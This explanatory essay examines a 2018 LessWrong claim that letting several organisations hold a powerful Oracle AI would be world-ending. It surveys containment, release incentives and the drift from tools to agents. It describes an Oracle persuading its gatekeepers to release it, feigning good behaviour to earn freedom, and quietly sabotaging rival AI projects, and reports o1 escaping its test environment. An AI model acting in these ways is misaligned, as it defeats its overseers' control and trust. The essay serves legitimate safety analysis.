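# Several organisations holding a powerful Oracle AI: why this is called a world-ending failure, and who agrees

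## Oracle AI and the origin of the claim

An Oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that only answers people's questions. It replies in text and affects the world only when someone reads that text and acts on it. Researchers who study the risks of AI far more capable than humans have debated this design since the 2000s, mostly as a way to use such a system's knowledge without giving it any power.

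In 2018 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of that debate has taken place, took a much darker view. Under Ben Pace's post *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* (2018) ("x-risk" is existential risk, the extinction of humanity or a drastic and permanent loss of its potential), the commenter asserted that letting several organisations keep an Oracle AI for a significant time would end the world, and that everyone who had contributed anything useful on Oracles already recognised this. The commenter was making two claims, a forecast and a report of what some researchers believe, and either could be true without the other.

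### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares the Oracle with two other designs for a superintelligent system. He describes a genie, which tries to fulfil its owner's wishes, and a sovereign, which acts on its own goals. He regards both as obviously dangerous.

Suppose a health ministry wants to stop an epidemic. An Oracle would give it a document, perhaps the recipe for a vaccine, which officials could check, follow or throw away. A genie would carry out the order to stop the epidemic, and the ministry might learn only later that the genie had closed every airport on the continent to do it. A sovereign would decide from its own goals whether the epidemic mattered and what to do about it, without waiting for the ministry.

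A system is therefore defined as an Oracle by the channel between it and the world. Armstrong allows that an Oracle might even have a body, provided the body stays inside its enclosure and the system deals with people outside only through questions and answers. The definition also sets no limit on intelligence. His Oracle might reason a thousand times faster than a person, and its owners could train copies of it in different skills and network them into a committee that no group of humans could out-think. The worry about Oracles concerns systems far more capable than a very good search engine. They could design weapons, medicines or better AIs, and would need a human only to carry out the design.

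### Why confinement to answers looked safer

Containment means measures that keep an AI from acting except through its permitted answers. For example, a laboratory might run its Oracle on a computer with no outside connection and let staff exchange only text with it. Older texts refer to "boxing" the AI, or to an "AI-in-a-box".

The simplest argument for an Oracle AI is that a system which only answers questions would need no goals, and so could have no bad ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, reports in *Dreams of Friendliness* that people who reinvent the Oracle idea usually open with this argument. He replies that answering a hard question already requires goals, because the system has to decide what to think about, what information to gather, and which of an enormous number of possible answers to give. If it is to become powerful by rewriting its own code, it also has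 to choose among rewrites. All of these choices are directed at some target, which the builders can get wrong.

An Oracle can therefore be a misaligned AI, which is an AI whose goals conflict with human interests. For example, an Oracle that learned to produce answers people find convincing, and that prefers a convincing falsehood to an awkward truth, is misaligned even if it never does anything except answer. (Older texts call such a system "unfriendly AI", or UFAI.)

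Armstrong argues more carefully, granting that the Oracle may be misaligned but still calling it "strictly safer" than an AI free to act. One reason is that good containment removes the countless ways a superintelligence with access to a factory could escape, leaving mainly the possibility that it persuades someone to release it. Its builders can also add more checks once it is contained.

Armstrong also argues that builders would agree more easily on what makes an Oracle safe than on what makes a free-acting AI safe. Libertarians, communists, nationalists and religious groups would each want to give a free-acting AI their own values, and no two of them would call the same machine safe. They would all agree that a safe Oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. To estimate the difference, Armstrong uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest complete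 description of a thing. Human values need a very long description, so by this measure a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe Oracle.

He is right to warn against taking the measure literally, because a short phrase can hide difficult concepts. To follow "stay in the box", a machine must understand where it is and what its actions cause, and Armstrong himself calls defining space and time the biggest challenge in writing rules for an Oracle. Still, builders of an Oracle can leave out most of the moral argument that builders of a sovereign would have to settle.

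Armstrong stresses that none of this makes an Oracle safe in itself. A misaligned Oracle could manipulate the people who read its answers. It could promise them a world without hunger or disease in exchange for its freedom, or give them a brilliant technology with a flaw that nobody can detect. It might also become so important to the economy that nobody would dare turn it off. Armstrong cites a role-playing experiment as evidence that text alone can persuade people. Yudkowsky played a confined AI and other people played its gatekeeper, with ten dollars for any gatekeeper who refused to let him out. He persuaded the gatekeeper in three of five attempts. Five games between humans are thin evidence about a superintelligence, and ten dollars is a weak incentive to refuse, but the results do show that limiting an AI to text doesn't guarantee that it stays confined.

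### One contained Oracle, or several holders

That experiment, like most of the early writing, is about whether a single Oracle can be contained. It pits one AI that wants to get out against people who want to keep it in. Even a complete solution to the containment problem would not settle what happens once several organisations each have an Oracle.

A holder is an organisation that controls a copy of the system, while a customer can only query it. If a company runs an Oracle on its own servers and a bank pays it for answers, the company is a holder and the bank is a customer. The holder decides whether containment continues. A holder releases a contained AI by deliberately letting it act on its own. For example, a trading firm releases its Oracle if it lets the system buy and sell through the firm's accounts without waiting for staff.

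Kaj Sotala, an AI risk researcher, had distinguished between an AI escaping and being released before the LessWrong discussion. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he noted that many authors had examined how an AI might escape, and that they were generally cautious about promising to hold a much smarter mind against its will. He thought a careful design might still manage it by giving the AI some internal motivation to stay confined and adding external safeguards. But he pointed out that any confinement assumes the AI's builders want to keep it confined.

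When several organisations hold an Oracle, that assumption concerns all of them, rather than a single group who may well be the cautious researchers who designed the containment. Suppose one laboratory succeeds completely, and its Oracle never escapes or tries to. Everyone is then safe from a breakout there, but a second laboratory with its own Oracle may not use the same methods, or may use them for a year and then decide that a contained system is too slow.

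Armstrong remarks that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is irrelevant to building a safe Oracle, since both would want accurate answers from a machine that stayed confined. But they would ask it different questions, so the neutrality that makes an Oracle easier to specify also leaves its effect on the world up to whoever holds it. Armstrong mentions that owners could use Oracles selfishly or destructively, but he then analyses the danger from the AI itself. That focus is sensible for a study of containment, though it omits much of what matters in a world with many holders.

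Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, offers a partial explanation for why the single-Oracle question got so much more attention. Most discussion of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can), had followed one story, in which a single research group builds a single AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes against its creators' wishes and takes over the world. The longer work that the piece introduces, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, treats the risks as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several separate failures could be enough for disaster. Its analysis includes the ways an AI might gain autonomy and scenarios with different numbers of AIs.

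### The comment of 2018

A January 2018 post by Pace prompted the discussion. It set out the assumptions behind his plans for reducing existential risk from AI, and was not about Oracles. He wrote that alignment, the task of giving an AI goals that fit human interests, is hard, and that whether people get it right accounts for most of the difference between a good and a bad future with AGI. He expected researchers to remain unsure how far off AGI was until it was less than two years away, so he favoured plans that would work if it came soon. One of his practical rules was to focus on technical solutions rather than political or societal ones, because fields such as computer science and engineering seem to progress faster than macroeconomics or international relations. He admitted that he had no strong evidence for this.

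Sotala objected to that rule in the comments under Pace's post, using Oracle AI as his example. People had argued at length over whether anyone could box a superintelligence that wanted to escape, and had then looked for ways to make it want to stay. Even full success, he wrote, would be useless if other people had reasons to let their own AIs out. He also cited Seth Baum, another researcher on catastrophic risk, who had described beneficial AI as partly a social challenge because developers must be motivated to choose beneficial designs. One could try to avoid the social problem by being first to build an aligned superintelligence and having it take over the world. Sotala thought this extremely risky because a race to be first would leave no time to make the system safe, and preventing such a race is also a societal problem.

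Another participant in the thread argued more generally that a technical solution works only for the AI its inventors apply it to. Getting other teams to adopt it requires some social or political means, and without that, the solution can become global only if the first AI takes over by force.

The claim about several organisations was made in a reply to Sotala. The commenter was "pretty sure" that all useful contributors to Oracle research would consider it a "world-ending failure" to "let several organizations have an Oracle AI for a significant amount of time". According to the commenter, these researchers were instead working on whether someone who had the only Oracle AI for six months could "save the world rather than end it". The commenter thus accepted Sotala's point that containment is not enough, but denied that it was news to anyone doing good work in the area. Sotala questioned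 that denial in the same thread because he could not find the view in the published papers.

The companion question is as important to the position as the claim. The question is what an Oracle's holder could accomplish while it was contained, which assumes that it could be contained for a while. This leaves open the possibility that a sole holder would end the world too. On this view, a single holder is necessary for a good result, but the commenter did not say that it would be enough.

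In a follow-up, the commenter described the researchers' supposed aim more exactly, as using a safe Oracle to gain a decisive strategic advantage quickly and from there reach a future with aligned AI. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that one actor is able to impose its will on all others. For example, a government would have one if its Oracle had shown it how to disable every other country's weapons.

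If that government then set the rules for everyone else, the outcome would be unipolar, meaning that one actor holds the decisive power. In a multipolar outcome, several actors hold it. For example, five companies and two governments might have Oracles of about equal strength, and none of them could overrule the rest.

An organisation with the only Oracle for six months would have a temporary monopoly on advice, which is less than a decisive strategic advantage or a unipolar outcome. It would still have to ask the right questions, judge whether the answers were trustworthy and act on them in the physical world before anyone else caught up. It might do so through a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from causing an AI catastrophe. Six months is the only number in the comment, which gives no figure for "several" or "a significant amount of time".

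## What the claim says, premise by premise

The commenter of 2018 stated a conclusion and left out the argument for it. Four premises are enough to reconstruct one:

1. A powerful Oracle gives its holder the means to cause a global catastrophe, or to build an AI that would cause one.
2. Given several holders and enough time, one of them will do so, by intent or by error.
3. The other holders cannot prevent or repair it.
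4. Only a holder who acts first, while alone, can remove the danger.

The forecast of disaster depends only on premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 explains why the commenter then asked what a lone holder could do in six months.

### What is left without each premise

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) accepts that even its own proposal, a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions without pursuing goals, could affect the world through its users' decisions. It is harder to say whether answers could give a holder the means to end the world. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes an AI that outperforms the combined efforts of the world's top scientists and engineers. It says such an AI might be able to build a "prepotent" AI, meaning one that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has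 and that no group of people could stop. An Oracle with the same ability could write out the design for its holder to build. If Oracles never get that good, the claim fails, because the organisations holding them would only have excellent advisers, as many do now.

If instead every holder could destroy the world but none ever would, people would live in constant danger, but nobody could predict the end of the world from the number of holders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to take this possibility seriously in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argues that it would not be so alarming for a handful of actors to be able to launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million such actors would choose to. Malice that rare becomes dangerous when a great many people can act on it. With five holders, premise 2 has to rest on mistakes, or on motives that ordinary organisations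 share, such as the fear that a rival will strike first.

Competent organisations do make large mistakes. Bostrom recalls the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, for which American scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, and 8 at most. The yield was 15 megatons, because one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb contributed to the reaction when they had assumed it would not. The world has, however, survived for a long time with nuclear weapons. In the discussion under *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, one participant called nuclear war the most successfully managed existential risk so far. Another replied that survival proves little, since nobody would be around to observe the failure.

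If one holder causes a catastrophe, the others might be able to deal with it. For example, one organisation might release an engineered virus, and another might use its Oracle to design a vaccine within days. Many people would die, but the world would not end. Without premise 3, the claim is only a prediction of disasters that humanity survives.

Critch and Krueger define a prepotent AI as one that nobody can stop, which seems to rule this out, but whether an AI meets that definition depends on who is trying to stop it. A system that could overwhelm a world without Oracles might fail against four organisations that each have one, so the presence of several holders is a reason to doubt that they would be helpless. They would still have to act early. Critch and Krueger point out that people need a narrow range of temperature, air and food, and conclude that people could not survive most possible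 future states of the Earth.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure. They share it equally unless exactly one of them picks the right place. If neither knows where it is, each gets half on average. A defender who alone learns the location from an AI gets three quarters on average. If the attacker learns it too, each gets half again. The attacker's information removes the defender's advantage, but leaves the defender no worse off than if neither player knew the location. So rivalry between holders could end the world only if the Oracles' answers help attackers more than defenders, or if a single successful attack is enough.

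Without premise 4, disaster might still be the default, but people could avert it without a monopoly. Bostrom's hypothesis, for example, is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and people act from very diverse motives. He stresses that this does not mean civilisation is doomed. The world could restrict technology or change people's motives, though he thinks these have limited promise, and it could also build far stronger policing and global governance.

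An organisation with the only Oracle might impose such measures, but governments might also agree on them. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments banned the production of CFCs 14 years after scientists discovered that they damage the ozone layer. If similar agreements could work fast enough for Oracles, the comment becomes an argument for collective action rather than for a single holder.

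### Near certainty or unacceptable risk

The words "world-ending failure" suggest that catastrophe is nearly certain if several organisations hold a powerful Oracle. A weaker reading is that the risk is unacceptably high, which takes much less evidence to support. The chance of catastrophe is the chance that Oracles give their holders the means to cause one, times the chance that a holder then uses those means, times the chance that the others then fail to stop it. If each of these is 80%, the result is 51%, and if each is 50%, it is still 12.5%. To reach 95%, each would have to be about 98%.

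Someone who seriously doubts every step should therefore reject the strong reading, but may well accept the weak one, since few people would knowingly run a one-in-eight risk of extinction.

But whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the American bomb project would have done if the calculations had left a 1% chance of ending all life on Earth, and ten more years of study would have settled the question. He thinks they might have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would otherwise have the only bomb. Anyone who wants to prevent several organisations from holding Oracles likewise has to compare that risk with the risk that a single holder would make the fatal mistake or use its monopoly to rule everyone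 else permanently, and the commenter did not do so.

### The vague words

Much of the argument depends on the word "powerful", because the definition of an Oracle sets no minimum ability. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) uses the term "domain-specific oracles" for systems with limited capabilities, such as mathematical software. At the other extreme, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), people can turn essentially any AGI into an Oracle by constraining how it interacts with the world. Defining a powerful Oracle as one that gives its holder the means to cause a catastrophe makes premise 1 true by definition, but leaves open whether anybody will ever build such a system.

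A fairer test specifies the ability in advance, such as outperforming all the world's scientists combined. Even this test could miss a dangerous Oracle. Critch and Krueger note that a virus can kill an organism without being more intelligent than it, and that an AI would not need general intelligence to threaten humanity. An Oracle that knew only virology might be powerful enough to do so.

"Several" should refer to independent decision-makers, not copies of the Oracle. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as one stakeholder if it is united and organised enough to act like a single person, but they leave open when an institution meets this standard. By the same standard, a company with forty copies of an Oracle and one chain of command is one holder. It becomes two holders if its founders quarrel and each can use the system without the other's consent. Critch and Krueger expect high stakes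 to produce such quarrels. They also expect creators to sell copies of a powerful system and rivals to reproduce it, a prediction they call the "multiplicity thesis". Mattsson and colleagues add that building one Oracle would be evidence that more could exist. A sole holder may therefore not remain the only one for long.

How much time is "significant" depends on how fast holders can turn answers into something dangerous. If building an AI from an Oracle's design takes a year, five holders might get through six months safely. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), including Stuart Armstrong, propose in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* that Oracles be tested on a small scale by giving chess players an AI adviser that may be trying to make them lose. They say that relying on an Oracle would at best probably work for a short period. Their warning also applies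 to a sole holder, so a time limit is not by itself an argument against having several holders.

"World-ending" could mean at least three things. Bostrom sets his threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He chose a low bar because such losses would already justify drastic measures. Critch and Krueger consider only human extinction, which people can agree on more easily. Existential catastrophe falls between the two, since it covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's potential. This is the natural meaning for a comment under a post about existential risk. The choice of definition affects whether a monopoly can also count as world-ending. A sole holder who prevents extinction but then becomes a dictator whom nobody can ever remove has still caused an existential catastrophe,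 even though humanity survives.

### Holding a system and having access to it

A customer who cannot release someone else's Oracle can still get dangerous answers from it. People were arguing about this by 2005. On a mailing list, Michael Wilson called it "hopelessly naive" to make an Oracle generally available, because some fool would soon ask it how to build a self-improving AI to serve personal goals. He thought cautious, moral researchers who used one in secret would probably reduce the risk. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that the right to ask questions would obviously have to be limited, since those who had it would be "in a very powerful position". He added that someone who would question an Oracle unwisely might otherwise build a dangerous AI directly.

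Such limits may be necessary even if the Oracle is trying to help only the right people. Mattsson and colleagues model a conflict in which a defender picks a row of a payoff table $A$ and an attacker picks a column. Both can choose at random, the defender with probabilities $p$ and the attacker with probabilities $q$, so the defender's average payoff is $p^\top A q$, which the attacker tries to minimise. The AI tells the defender which $p$ guarantees the highest average payoff, $v$. Perhaps neither player could work this out unaided.

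If the answer is public, however, the attacker can use it to find an optimal strategy. The attacker looks for the columns against which the defender's plan yields exactly $v$, then solves a set of linear equations for the mixture of those columns that makes every row in that plan yield $v$. In almost all such games the equations have a single solution, which is much easier to compute than the defender's plan was. An AI that cannot tell attackers from defenders therefore can't always give defenders full help without also giving attackers their best plan.

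The damage is limited because a defender who follows the advice still gets at least $v$, whatever the attacker knows. Defenders who never saw the advice, or cannot act on it, are at greater risk. An Oracle's holder can also choose what to publish. In another game, revealing only some facts raises the defender's average payoff from a half to three quarters, while revealing everything leaves it at a half. Or the holder can vet customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do by giving some frontier models to approved parties first. All of these precautions rely on the holder to control what users get from the system, and a holder who wants a dangerous answer can skip them.

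### Hard cases

The claim as worded does not cover a company that sells answers to a billion people, because the company is one holder, but the danger may be just as great. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, and that no threat would deter them. At that rate, a billion customers would include over a thousand such people, while five holders would probably include none. Safety would depend on how well the company screens its customers and their questions.

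If an organisation publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, everyone with the computers to run the model becomes a holder. Nobody can take the file back or make its new owners keep the system contained. If the Oracle is powerful, the claim looks strongest here, because even if a malicious holder is unlikely among five organisations, there may well be one among thousands. If only four organisations own data centres that can run the system, publication creates just four holders until the hardware gets cheaper.

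Two allied governments with common inspectors could count as one holder or two, depending on the inspectors' powers. If the inspectors can physically stop either government from misusing or releasing its Oracle, neither government can make a dangerous decision alone, and the arrangement may be safer than a single holder whom nobody inspects. If the inspectors can only write reports, there are two holders. The count might also change during a crisis, when one government could expel the inspectors.

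Premise 1 could hold even if the Oracle is no better than a human expert. Any large organisation can already hire experts, but few employ a hundred thousand virologists, and a holder could run a hundred thousand copies of the Oracle day and night. The relevant comparison is between everything the holder can get from the system and everything it could get from the people it might hire.

Five holders who each keep an Oracle for one week would probably not have time to build much, but they could ask for designs and store the answers. Taking the Oracles away on the eighth day would not remove the stored answers, so the danger could last for years. A one-week limit is reassuring only if somebody also controls what the holders ask and keep.

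### Three claims that resemble this one

Many people who worry about Oracles expect them to escape. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, model this by assuming that at least one of an Oracle's possible answers would eventually lead to its release. That danger exists even with a single holder. Perfect containment would remove it, but a holder could still build a weapon to an Oracle's design or release the system.

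The two dangers overlap when an Oracle talks its holder into releasing it. Critch and Krueger classify a deployment as voluntary if confusing moral arguments convince the developers to go ahead, even if an AI produced those arguments, and as involuntary if the system gets out without the developers' permission. On their classification, a persuaded holder still makes the decision, so several holders would mean several people to persuade.

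Forecasts that competing AIs will fight are about systems that act, and a contained Oracle only answers questions. The 2018 claim does not depend on the Oracles' holders going to war, though they might. Even if all the holders are friends, one laboratory could cause the failure by misjudging an AI it has built to cure cancer. Automated systems can also do harm together without being hostile. Critch and Krueger give the example of the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which resulted from interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms.

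Markets might also displace people slowly. In Critch and Krueger's version, companies run entirely by AI outcompete human institutions in finance and manufacturing, and later in mining and oil. Eventually these companies trade mostly with each other and can expand without people, who then have no bargaining power. Pollution and the loss of resources could then make the Earth uninhabitable, even though no single organisation chose to do anything dangerous. Even if a lone Oracle holder stopped every rival from building a catastrophic AI, this process might continue.

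## How a contained Oracle comes to act on its own

Even perfect containment does not protect against a second group that frees its own AI on purpose. Sotala gives several reasons why a group might do so.

The danger is that someone releases a powerful misaligned AI without knowing what it is, or without caring enough. If the freed AI instead has goals that fit human interests, or is too weak to do much damage, the second group may just make a lot of money. Whoever releases a misaligned AI might not need to do much technical work, since, as the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out in 2012, an Oracle is a short step from a misaligned AI.

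### Reasons to release an Oracle

Sotala writes most about profit. Businesses have always automated what they could because machines are often cheaper and better than people, and he expects them to automate management too. An AI in charge of a company could think faster than its executives, take in more information and work towards a single purpose without office politics. Competitors would then need their own AIs, and would want them to be more capable and freer to act. He thinks this pressure will start while AI is still narrow and grow as AI becomes more general.

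He admits that fear of an expensive malfunction may hold back large, established companies. Startups have more reason to gamble, because autonomous AI might let them overtake those companies. He cites Knight Capital as evidence that some firms will accept such risks. The American trading company lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault.

Knight's loss shows that a company will trust software with so much money that a failure can cripple the business. It is much weaker evidence about what Knight's managers would have done with a system they thought might kill them, because they were risking money rather than their lives and presumably believed that the software worked.

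*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, also takes its main example from the trading industry. Its section "Oracles are likely to be released" describes high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. An algorithm may earn more if it is faster or can combine more kinds of knowledge, so Sotala and Yampolskiy expect traders to adopt most advances towards general AI quickly, and doubt that Oracles will remain pure Oracles for long. They expect the same in any broad field with high stakes, opponents and a need for speed, such as warfare, fraud detection and corporate management.

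The military examples are older than the current generation of AI. At the time of the survey, the US military wanted to move the people who operate robotic weapons from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A person in the loop has to give the order before a weapon fires, while a person on the loop watches and can interrupt. Human Rights Watch had reported in 2012 that the operators of some missile defences had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. The missiles were too fast to allow more human control, so this could happen even if everyone involved still believed in it.

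Sotala also lists criminal and terrorist reasons, without giving an example. An extortion gang, for instance, might steal a copy of an Oracle and release it to attack banks' computers. The gang would then be a holder too, so poor security at one of the original holders would be enough, even if none of them were criminal. Unlike most people, the few terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible would be attracted by the danger of release.

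Some people might free an AI for its own sake. A few philosophers have asked whether machines could have moral rights, and not everyone would accept confining one. Sotala adds that designers might come to see an AI as something like their child and think it deserved freedom, even if they knew that nothing in it corresponded to suffering. A single engineer with the right passwords might act on such feelings, though an organisation with a board and a legal department seems unlikely to.

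Mistaken confidence is probably a more common danger, since it requires neither greed nor malice. Holders might think that their AI is too weak to be a threat, or that they have succeeded in giving it human values. Sotala noted in 2016 that AI researchers used no confinement and connected many of their systems directly to the internet. He thought this reasonable because those systems were nowhere near general intelligence, and he hoped that researchers would add safeguards as they came closer. But nothing obvious marks the point at which this stops being reasonable. Years of excellent answers would not prove that an Oracle was safe either, because a misaligned one might also give them if it expected good behaviour to earn its release.

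Sotala takes his last reason, desperation, from the economist James Miller. Someone close to death, perhaps because they are ill or their side is losing a war, might free an AI they know is dangerous. This is rational if they care mostly about their own survival. Suppose the leaders of a defeated country expect to be executed within a month. They think they have a 1% chance of surviving if they do nothing and a 5% chance if they release their Oracle. The possibility that it will also kill everybody else hardly affects their decision, because they would almost certainly have died anyway.

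### When people obey a contained Oracle

An Oracle could also gain control without anyone releasing it. People would keep the formal right to reject its advice but stop using that right. They might not have time to check an answer, or understand it well enough to object. After the system had been right for several years, following it would be routine, and anyone who disagreed would have to explain why.

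Under the heading "Oracles will become authorities", Sotala and Yampolskiy collect examples from much simpler systems. One is APACHE, a program that gave doctors medical advice. In 1992, two researchers warned that as doctors came to trust it, they might act on its recommendations automatically and find them increasingly hard to challenge, until the program was in effect dictating treatment. Their survey offers no evidence that this happened.

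Another example is the bureaucrat, who may follow a procedure to the letter so that nobody can blame him for the result. Doing whatever an AI recommends would protect him even better. The survey also mentions robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. A soldier who has learned to trust the robot and shoots where it points is arguably already carrying out its orders, so giving the robot a gun would change little.

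Sotala later imagined the same thing happening to a whole company. Google starts following an AI's advice on product launches and strategy, which makes it even more powerful. At the AI's prompting, the company takes increasingly questionable steps, and by then society cannot stop it. The AI writes hard-to-understand code that detects other organisations' AI projects and quietly sabotages them. Google becomes the dominant power in the world, although officially the AI has only given advice.

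A program is text, so an Oracle can give one as an answer without breaking its containment. If the holder runs the program without understanding it, the Oracle is acting on the world through it. Containment only works here if the holder refuses to run what it can't check, and a holder with impatient competitors will find this hard.

Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that Oracles alone do not solve the risk from AI, because owners can turn one into a free-acting system relatively easily and many will have reasons to. They still think that an Oracle is safer than a free-acting AI for as long as it stays an Oracle, and they include it among the most promising medium-term proposals, as a possible step towards AIs that can safely act for themselves.

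### Can a system that only advises compete?

The survey treats releasing an Oracle as a temptation, but the essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that it is closer to a necessity, because systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise. A "tool AI" gives people information and leaves them to act on it, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, while an "agent AI" acts for itself. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist, had proposed that people should expect future general AI to resemble Google Maps. An Oracle also leaves the acting to people, so most of Gwern's argument applies to it.

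Part of the argument is about speed and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, speeding up the rest can make the whole process at most $1/h$ times faster. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for human approval can become at most twice as fast, however good its software becomes.

Removing people from the process therefore saves a larger share of the time as AI improves. Suppose an AI needs nine minutes to work out a plan and a manager needs one minute to approve it. Removing the manager would save a tenth of the time. If the next version needs only five seconds, removing the manager would save more than nine tenths of the time and make the process thirteen times as fast.

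People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which each player is a human working with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and the human picked from its suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square. Humans now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

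But chess is a closed game and quick to play. In many of the fields where an Oracle would be most valuable, human approval takes up little of the total time. Suppose officials spend ten days studying an Oracle's design for a vaccine, and the trials and manufacturing then take 300 days. Skipping the study would save about 3% of the total. By Gwern's own reasoning, the motive to release an Oracle is strong for a trading firm but weak for a vaccine laboratory.

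The argument also holds that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point to within one degree, in a range of a thousand degrees. If it tests random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand tests. If it can choose each temperature, it can halve the remaining range each time by testing the middle, and finish in about ten tests. In simple problems of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

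Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent, given enough data to learn when acting helps, must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool.

This is a good argument about intelligence, but much of it doesn't apply to containment. Most of the "actions" on Gwern's list take place inside a computer. A system chooses which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem, or which examples to study next. An Oracle could do all of this and still affect the world only through its answers. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, started by learning to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which it could have done on isolated computers. Containment limits a system's intelligence only where the system has to experiment on the outside world,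 for example by searching the live internet or trying to grip things with a robot arm.

Not everyone accepts the economic conclusion either. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is on Gwern's reading list, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that specialised tools will win in the market despite the advantages of agents. Gwern concedes that the law, or fear of rare but terrible failures, may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

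The Oracle might even recommend its own release. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on LessWrong, describes a case in which someone tells a tool AI to find the best realistic plan for reaching a goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources and may be far better than the others at getting things done, so the best plan may be to let it act. The AI could recommend this without deceiving anyone. The recommendation could be an entirely correct answer to the question and still be disastrous if the question left out something the owner cares about.

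### From chatbots to agents

According to these arguments, companies with a useful adviser would soon turn it into an agent, and this has largely happened. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, at first worked roughly like an Oracle, replying in text to typed questions. Outside programmers had already tried to go further with an earlier model, GPT-3. Within weeks of OpenAI offering access to it in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line so it could give instructions to a computer, and tried to make it run by itself.

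*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) states that AI agents can increasingly carry out professional and personal tasks with limited human involvement. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, the project's website (AI Agent Index, 2025) documented 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It describes many launches and major updates in 2024 and 2025, with releases accelerating sharply as the agents became more autonomous.

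The Index grades autonomy by level, with less human intervention at the higher levels. Chat products are at levels 1 to 3, and agents that operate a web browser are at 4 or 5. Agents for businesses are at level 1 or 2 during design but at 3 to 5 once deployed. Containment was therefore lost gradually, as developers gave models more things to do and customers set them to work with less supervision.

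Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomy to spread under pressure, in fields where a slow decision means defeat. But a person who uses an agent to fill in web forms or handle office work could often approve each step and lose only a few minutes. If people give up supervision to save so little effort, the survey may have underestimated how readily they would give it up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI companies are trying to make AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. This explanation comes from severe critics of the companies rather than from the companies themselves, but it attributes nothing sinister to them and matches what Gwern predicted.

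They also argue that some of the change comes from training. As developers train AIs to be more effective, the systems tend to become more driven and agent-like, whether or not anyone wanted that. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment during an evaluation to fix broken tests. If they are right, a company that wants only a better adviser may end up with something that is partly an agent.

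None of these companies had to overcome a fear of extinction before letting their AI act. OpenAI, for example, did restrict ChatGPT to text, but not because it thought the model would otherwise destroy the world. The shift to agents is strong evidence that owners will let an AI act when this is profitable and seems safe, but only weak evidence about what they would do with an Oracle they believed could kill them. The Index covers only agents, so it also doesn't show how many organisations have chosen to keep their systems as advisers. With a powerful Oracle, though, it would not help much if a few holders chose this and another let its Oracle act.

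Three years is much longer than the six months that the 2018 commenter gave a sole holder. But developers spent part of those years making unreliable models good enough to act at all. A far more capable Oracle would not have that problem, and could write most of the software for its own release.

### Would fear of extinction stop them?

A holder who understands the danger has a strong selfish reason to keep an Oracle contained. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was then a PhD student at Berkeley, made a general version of this argument in August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He very roughly guessed a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further efforts by those who worry most about the long-term future. One of his reasons was that the institutions developing AI would be careful, since extinction would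 be as bad for them as for everyone else.

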